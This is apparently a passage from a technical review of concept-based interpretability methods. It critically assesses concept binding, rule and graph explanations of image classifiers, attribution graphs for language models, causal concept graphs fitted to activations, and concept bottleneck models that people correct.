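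Steering did not show which description is better, because changing the activations with either kind of probe made the model predict the legal moves for the altered board almost without error. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores squares and colours separately. To use their method, the analyst must know in advance which parts to look for, which is easy for a board game but much harder for ordinary photographs.

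Networks may also bind concepts with something like a shared tag. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes research on language models in which the vectors for two linked concepts have the same values in a "binding subspace". If a text says where several people live, one probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third pairs each name with the country that has a matching tag. An analyst can add this one probe for the link to the ordinary concept vectors, instead of fitting a vector for "Greg lives in Italy". Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models combining images with text tag objects by location, whatever the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of this system.

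### Rules and graphs of parts

Earlier work on spatial arrangement used concepts to locate the parts of an object, then described their positions in a separate model. It did not examine how the network itself binds properties to objects.

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) trained three image classifiers to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Both classes contain the same parts, so a list of the concepts in a picture can't distinguish them. They applied concept vectors at every position in a layer to find the parts, and recorded which parts were above or to the left of others. They gave these facts for 100 pictures to a program that learns logical rules. For two of the networks, it learned the rule that a picture shows a normal face if it has a nose above a mouth and another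 part above the nose.

The rules agreed with the networks on more than 99% of 1,998 test pictures. This is weak evidence about how the networks decide, because the networks were more than 99% accurate. Any rule that sorted the faces correctly would agree with them about as often, whatever the networks relied on. A face with one eye moved to the chin would be a better test, since the rule still accepts it.

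*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses graphs instead of rules. For each class, such as "fire engine", the method automatically finds the most important visual parts. Each part becomes a node in a graph, and the arrows between nodes encode the parts' positions. A second network learns to reproduce the classifier's output from these graphs, and the method calculates how much each part and arrow contributed. When the researchers moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the contributions of the arrows connected to the wheels fell.

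They also used the graphs to correct 119 misclassified pictures by replacing a part that counted against the right class with a better example from another picture of that class. This left 5 pictures misclassified, compared with 117 when they used random patches and 115 when they replaced parts that were already good. The graphs identified parts that mattered, but the replacements changed what those parts looked like, so the corrections are little evidence of whether the classifier used the arrangement.

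Another experiment by Ge and colleagues bears more directly on how parts are arranged. They trained a classifier on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each class shown in a single pose, and the graphs linked many of its errors to the positions of the parts. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose had no effect. This fits the explanation that position caused the errors, although new poses also change how the parts look.

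Rabold and others later developed the logical rules into a method called CoReX, which Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) describe in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. CoReX no longer needs labelled examples of each part of an object, because it starts from the parts of the network that contributed most to the classification. Under one rule, an object is a teapot and not a vase if the spout is to the right of the handle, so the rule covers only teapots that face right.

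Finzel and colleagues also switched off the concepts in the rules to test whether the networks needed them. For the rearranged faces, the F1 score on test pictures fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For teapots and vases, it stayed at 1.00, even though the rules had matched the network's answers on 99.7% of the pictures. A rule can therefore predict a network's answers almost perfectly using concepts that the network doesn't need. The test removes whole concepts, so even the drop for faces doesn't show that the network used the concepts' positions.

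### Recognizing new combinations

A network trained on red cubes and blue spheres should also recognize a blue cube. Uselis and colleagues proved what this requires in an idealized case where each concept has two values, such as red or blue and cube or sphere, and every combination is possible. A linear classifier learns from some of the combinations and must then classify all of them correctly, with the same probabilities whichever permitted set it learned from. Under these conditions, the activations must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the shift from red to blue must be at right angles to the shift from cube to sphere.

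In the three model families tested, including CLIP, sums of this kind explained only 40% to 60% of the variation relevant to the concepts. The average cosine similarity between shifts in different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models that were closer to additive also recognized unseen combinations better, though this correlation doesn't show that additivity was the cause.

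The theorem does not show that such models bind properties to objects. Uselis and colleagues describe each picture by a list of concept values and acknowledge that such a list cannot capture binding or spatial relations. In their example, a model trained on pictures of a cat on a person should still detect the person when the person is on the cat, but it can do so without representing which of them is on top.

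For pictures with several objects, the theorem's implications depend on how the analyst defines the concepts. If the concepts are "striped", "plain", "triangle" and "square", exact additivity would give the two pictures at the start of this section the same activations, so the activations would not show which texture belongs to which shape. If the concepts are "texture of the triangle" and "texture of the square", the pictures have different values, (striped, plain) and (plain, striped), and a sum of perpendicular parts can differ between them. The separate probes for each object in CLIP use concepts of this second kind. But "striped" then has one vector for triangles and another for squares, and the theorem does not require the two vectors to be related.

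## Which concept depends on which inside the model

One concept inside a network can depend on another without the reverse being true, for instance if the network detects wheels first and then uses them to detect trucks. Neither a TCAV score nor the angle between two concept vectors can show this. Several newer methods draw such dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each concept to the concepts that depend on it, but the arrows mean different things in different papers.

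### Three graphs of the same concepts

A world graph shows which concepts cause which in reality. A data graph shows which concepts tend to occur together in a dataset. A model graph shows which internal representations a network computes from which others.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) studies a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as young or not. Three of the paper's concepts show how the graphs can differ.

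| Graph | Links among age, grey hair and glasses | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| World | Age → grey hair, age → glasses | Dye someone's hair grey: the person gets no older |
| Data | Every pair, including grey hair and glasses | Count how often each pair occurs together |
| Model | Grey hair → predicted age | Edit the hair in the photograph and run the network again |

The arrow between age and grey hair points in opposite directions in the world graph and the model graph. Ageing turns hair grey, but the network receives only pixels and has to infer age from signs such as hair colour. The data graph also links grey hair to glasses. Neither causes the other, but both are more common among older people.

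Bjøru and colleagues tested the network by editing photographs. Giving a man grey hair changed his classification to old, while adding glasses didn't change either person's classification in the example. Two photographs are too few to show that the network ignores glasses in general. The world graph is also partly an assumption, because a language model assigned the direction of its arrows.

One advantage of the model graph over the other two is that the direction of an arrow between layers is certain. An image classifier runs its layers in a fixed order, so a later layer can depend on an earlier one but never the reverse. The analyst only has to find out whether the arrow exists.

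### Linking concepts across layers

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, extended TCAV from class scores to concepts in later layers. Their method needs no labels and has three steps:

1. It divides 50 photographs of a class, such as tow trucks, into regions with similar activations. It starts at the last layer and subdivides each region at the layer before.
2. At each layer, it runs the regions through the network separately and groups the ones with similar activations. Each group is a concept, and the group's average activation is its centre.
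3. It calculates the strength of the link between each earlier concept and each later one.

As in TCAV, the method takes a small step along the vector for the earlier concept, but it checks whether the activations at the later layer move closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's regions for which they do. If a step towards "wheel" has this effect on 45 of 50 regions that show a wheel on a road, the link has a strength of 0.9. (The printed formula counts steps that increase the distance. This looks like a sign error, since the explanation beside it describes the opposite.)

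In one standard image classifier, the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" at one layer were linked to "wheel on the road" at the next. At the last layer, both the truck and its surroundings strongly influenced the "tow truck" score. Across ten classes and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 roughly a third of the way through and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and the background.

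Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to investigate mistakes. In one example, a network classified a tricycle with a folding hood as a rickshaw. The network's activations for the wheel and handlebars were closest to concepts from the tricycle graph, but from the second of four layers onwards, its activations for the hood and background were closest to rickshaw concepts. The hood is a plausible cause of the error, but Kowal and colleagues did not test this by removing it from the picture.

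The evidence for the concepts is better than the evidence for the links between them. Suppressing the discovered concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. To test the links, Kowal and colleagues averaged link strengths over every path from a concept to the class and found that this average correlated positively with the class score for that concept's regions. But if every concept links to every concept in the next layer, swapping the strengths of two links between the same pair of later layers doesn't change the average, so this test can't show that any particular link is right. A direct test would suppress "wheel" and check whether "wheel on the road" weakens more than "tree".

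The links also have TCAV's weaknesses. A link of 0.9 may represent a tiny effect, and if the vector for "wheel" is entangled with asphalt, a link attributed to wheels may be due to asphalt.

### Tracing one answer in a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how a language model arrives at a particular next token. They train a transcoder, the kind of network that Palit and colleagues used to trace probes, to stand in for part of each layer. In a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For the prompt under study, they therefore add the replacement's errors back in, so that its output matches the original's exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position in the text takes from the others.

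With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum:

*input to feature t = sum over earlier features s of (strength of s × weight from s to t)*

Each term is one arrow, and its value is a feature's strength multiplied by its weight. Suppose "Michael Jordan" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "basketball", and another feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.2. Their arrows are 1.5 and −0.4, so the "basketball" feature receives a total of 1.1. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs.

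When the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main routes. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other led from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected the other group much less. This is good evidence that the two routes run in parallel.

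Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, also used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One computed the last digit from 6 and 9, and another estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the graph because the tens digit stayed the same. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which part of the answer would change than what the new digit would be.

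Ameisen and colleagues also tested pairs of features systematically by switching off the earlier feature in the original model and measuring how much the later one changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is much stronger evidence than the path averages for the Visual Concept Connectome, because it checks individual dependences against changes inside the original model. The predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

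Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't explain steps that depend on attention, which is a large gap. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss a concept whose suppression by another concept affects the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduces software for making these graphs with other models and describes them as only partly revealing a model's steps.

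An attribution graph covers a single prompt. The weights between features hold for every prompt, but many of them connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of co-activation:

*adjusted weight = weight × average of (strength of s × strength of t) ÷ average strength of t*

The adjustment changes a weight of 5 between two features that never occur together to 0. It combines the model graph with the data graph, and its second factor is close to the formula behind the co-activation graphs for sparse autoencoders. It made many more of the connections interpretable, but some very small weights became strong links mainly because the features often occurred together. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as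 that feature.

### A causal graph fitted to activations

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, estimate arrows from the features' activity alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 355 million parameters, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests. For each test, they took the 64 features that were active most often and searched for weights that predict each feature's strength from the strengths of the others. The search minimizes

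*prediction error + penalty on the weights + penalty on cycles*

A cycle is a loop such as A → B → A. The penalty removes loops almost entirely, so the features can be ordered with every arrow pointing forwards. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible number.

The direction of these arrows is doubtful because it depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose feature A has an average squared strength of 4, feature B has one of 1, and the cosine similarity of their strengths across the questions is 0.5. Predicting one feature from the other reduces the error by 0.5² times the predicted feature's average squared strength. An arrow from B to A reduces the error by 1, while an arrow from A to B reduces it by 0.25. The method draws B → A because A has larger values, not because GPT-2 computes A from B. The small penalty on the weights hardly affects this. Multiplying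 B's strength by 4 and dividing its dictionary vector by 4 would describe the same activations equally well but reverse the arrow.

A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. GPT-2 computes that layer's activations from the layer before, so it can't compute one of these features from another. An arrow between two of them could at most summarize a dependence that arose earlier. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning probably spans several layers and that graphs across layers might describe it better.

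The paper's main result is a score for causal fidelity, based on 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random ones. A feature's effect is the average change in the features its arrows point to when its strength is set to zero. The score is the average ratio of an effect in the first group to one in the second, with each ratio capped at 10.

| How they chose the features | Fidelity score |
|---|---|
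| Most outgoing arrows in the graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Highest activity | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The score does not show that the arrows describe GPT-2, because Meherab and colleagues calculate the changes from the fitted weights instead of rerunning GPT-2. Setting a feature of strength 2 to zero changes the prediction for a neighbour by 2 × the arrow's weight, whether or not the arrow corresponds to anything in GPT-2. A graph whose arrows all reflected only correlation could still get a high score.

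The comparison with random features is also uneven. Many random features had no outgoing arrows, so their effect was zero and the ratio reached the limit of 10. Meherab and colleagues call 5.65 a lower bound because of this limit, but they also suggest comparing only with features that have outgoing arrows, which could well lower the score. The score also doesn't test individual arrows, because it averages over all the arrows from a feature. The method mostly produces a data graph of GPT-2's features. Researchers would have to switch off features in GPT-2 itself, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their model, to show that the method has found part of the model graph.

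### Building the dependence into a model

A designer can build in the model graph instead of searching for it. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept can change the final answer but not the other concepts. The hierarchical embedding models described earlier pass a correction from a child concept to its parent. Other designs allow more general relations between concepts.

| Design | How it predicts the concepts | What a correction can change |
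|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each from the image alone | Only the corrected concept |
| Sequence | Each from the image and the concepts before it | Later concepts in the sequence |
| Covariance matrix | All together, with an estimate of how their scores vary together | Every correlated concept |
| Learned graph | Each partly from its neighbours in a graph fitted during training | Neighbouring concepts |
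| Causal graph | Effects from their causes | Effects, but not causes |

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such designs with a grid that has a 1 wherever the concept in the row may influence the concept in the column. If the concepts are independent, only the diagonal is filled. A sequence fills every cell on one side of the diagonal, and a causal graph without cycles fills only some of those cells. A covariance matrix gives a symmetric grid, which can't represent a one-way dependence.

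A medical example with invented numbers shows what a correction does. A model gives a patient a score of −1 for "smokes" and −2 for "lung cancer", which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 12%. Both scores have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. A doctor confirms that the patient smokes, and the model raises that score to 3. With a covariance matrix, the other score changes too:

*new score = old score + (covariance ÷ variance of the corrected score) × size of the correction*

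For lung cancer this is −2 + (2 ÷ 4) × 4 = 0, a probability of 50%. If the doctor instead confirms lung cancer and the model sets that score to 3, the score for smoking becomes −1 + (2 ÷ 4) × 5 = 1.5, or 82%. (The percentages ignore the spread around each score.)

| Design | Lung cancer, after the doctor confirms smoking | Smoking, after the doctor confirms lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 27% |
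| Covariance matrix | 50% | 82% |
| Causal graph, smoking → lung cancer | Rises | 27% |

The causal graph leaves smoking at 27% because giving someone lung cancer would not make them a smoker. But a doctor's confirmed diagnosis is evidence that the patient smokes. So when a person corrects a mistaken prediction, the covariance matrix uses information that the causal graph leaves out. The causal graph is suited to predicting what would happen if someone changed the concept itself.

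### Accuracy after corrections

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) combines a causal graph with an ordinary concept predictor. The designer supplies the graph's arrows, and the model learns the probabilities from data. After someone corrects a concept, the model multiplies the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of *α* on the causal graph and 1 − *α* on the predictor. When only one yes-or-no concept remains uncorrected, this gives a weighted average of the two scores, measured in log-odds. Suppose the predictor gives lung cancer a score of −2, and the causal graph gives it a score of 0 for smokers. The result is −1.4 (20%) if *α* is 0.3, and −0.2 (45%) if *α* is 0.9.

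Chen and Zhao's model and five other bottleneck models had similar accuracy after corrections when the test data resembled the training data. The differences were much larger when the researchers rotated the pictures by 180 degrees. The rotation reduced the accuracy of the concept predictions from over 92% to below 20% for pairs of handwritten digits, and from over 85% to about 50% for faces. Chen and Zhao's model then beat the next best model by 23% on digits after one correction, and by 24% on faces after two.

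Much of this advantage probably comes from ignoring the picture. Chen and Zhao set *α* to 0.9 for these tests. On rotated pictures, accuracy kept rising as *α* approached 1, the value at which the predictor has no influence on the uncorrected concepts. For the digits, the graph was also guaranteed to be correct, because the researchers had used it to generate the labels.

These experiments also don't show whether the direction of the arrows in the causal graph matters. Chen and Zhao corrected causes before their effects, so by the time they corrected a concept, its causes were already known and didn't need updating. In that case, the causal graph gives the same probabilities as ordinary conditioning, so the results show only the value of knowing which concepts go together.

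*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns its own graph of concepts. Each concept's activation is partly a weighted sum of its neighbours' activations, so correcting one concept also changes those linked to it. The graph improved accuracy after corrections, both with and without labelled concepts. Before any corrections, it raised accuracy on bird species from 78.45% to 80.03%, but the concept predictions got worse, with AUROC falling from 70.40% to 68.33%.

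Better accuracy doesn't show that the learned links are correct. When Xu and colleagues replaced the learned graph with one based on 50 pairs of concepts that ChatGPT labeled as highly correlated, accuracy on birds was 77.69%, compared with 77.14% for the learned graph. Some learned links also reflect similarity rather than dependence, because they connect descriptions of much the same thing, such as "a loud, harsh cry" and "a raucous call".

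Kalampalikis and colleagues compared several designs on birds before any corrections. In their own model, the designer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. An optional side channel carries information that the concepts leave out.

| Design | Species correct | Concepts correct | Training time, relative to independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73.8% | 80.9% | 1 |
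| Sequence | 67.0% | 94.2% | 14.1 |
| Covariance matrix | 70.6% | 90.3% | 9.2 |
| Specified links, no side channel | 71.1% | 85.7% | 2.4 |
| Specified links, side channel | 72.9% | 86.8% | 2.5 |

All the models with relations predicted the concepts more accurately than the independent model but the species less accurately. Their lower species accuracy may be partly because the sequence and covariance models pass on only yes-or-no values, while the independent model passes on probabilities, which can carry extra information.

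In a test on clothing, correcting the concepts revealed this extra information. The eight concepts could not distinguish some classes, since T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all "tops", and even a classifier given the true concepts reached only 60% accuracy. The independent model scored 91.2%, so its concept predictions must have carried other information about the picture. Its accuracy fell towards 60% as people's corrections replaced those predictions. On birds, some corrections also reduced the accuracy of the independent and covariance models. The model with specified links and a side channel improved consistently. Its accuracy at deciding whether a celebrity was smiling rose from 80.9% to about 84.5% after corrections to all seven concepts.

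Limiting which concepts could influence each class stopped the leakage. With only the links between concepts specified, and no side channel, the clothing model still scored 90.3%, above the 60% that the true concepts allow. The limits brought its score down to 57.3%.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

A graph built into one model does not explain how another model works. If a hospital already uses a network to read scans, building a new bottleneck model with an arrow from smoking to lung cancer reveals nothing about how the existing network works. The designer put that arrow there, so it is not a discovery even in the new model.

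Defenders of built-in structure can reply that people can at least check and correct it. A doctor can change "smokes" and see which predictions change, and the designer can remove a wrong arrow and retrain the model. With an attribution graph, researchers first have to establish that an arrow describes the network at all, and they may have to do so again for the next prompt.

This reply assumes that the model's answer passes through the named concepts. In the clothing test, Kalampalikis and colleagues' model scored 92.4% with its side channel and 57.1% without it. Much of its accuracy therefore depended on the side channel, which correcting a concept does not affect. To limit this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the channel off at random during training and measure how much the model relies on it. A concept's label may also not match what the model detects. Heidemann and colleagues' model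 predicted bill features for headless birds, so in a model like theirs, an arrow from "bill" would start from something other than the bill.

The reply is persuasive for someone still choosing a model, if the designers have tested for leakage. The drop in performance can be small. On birds, Kalampalikis and colleagues' model scored 72.9%, compared with 74.9% for an ordinary network. Of the two options, only tracing followed by experiments is available to someone who has to audit a network already in use.

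Built-in graphs could still help the auditor indirectly. In a bottleneck model that doesn't leak, the designer knows which concepts the model computes from which others. Running a method such as Kowal and colleagues' on such a model would show how many of the true arrows it finds and how many false ones it adds.
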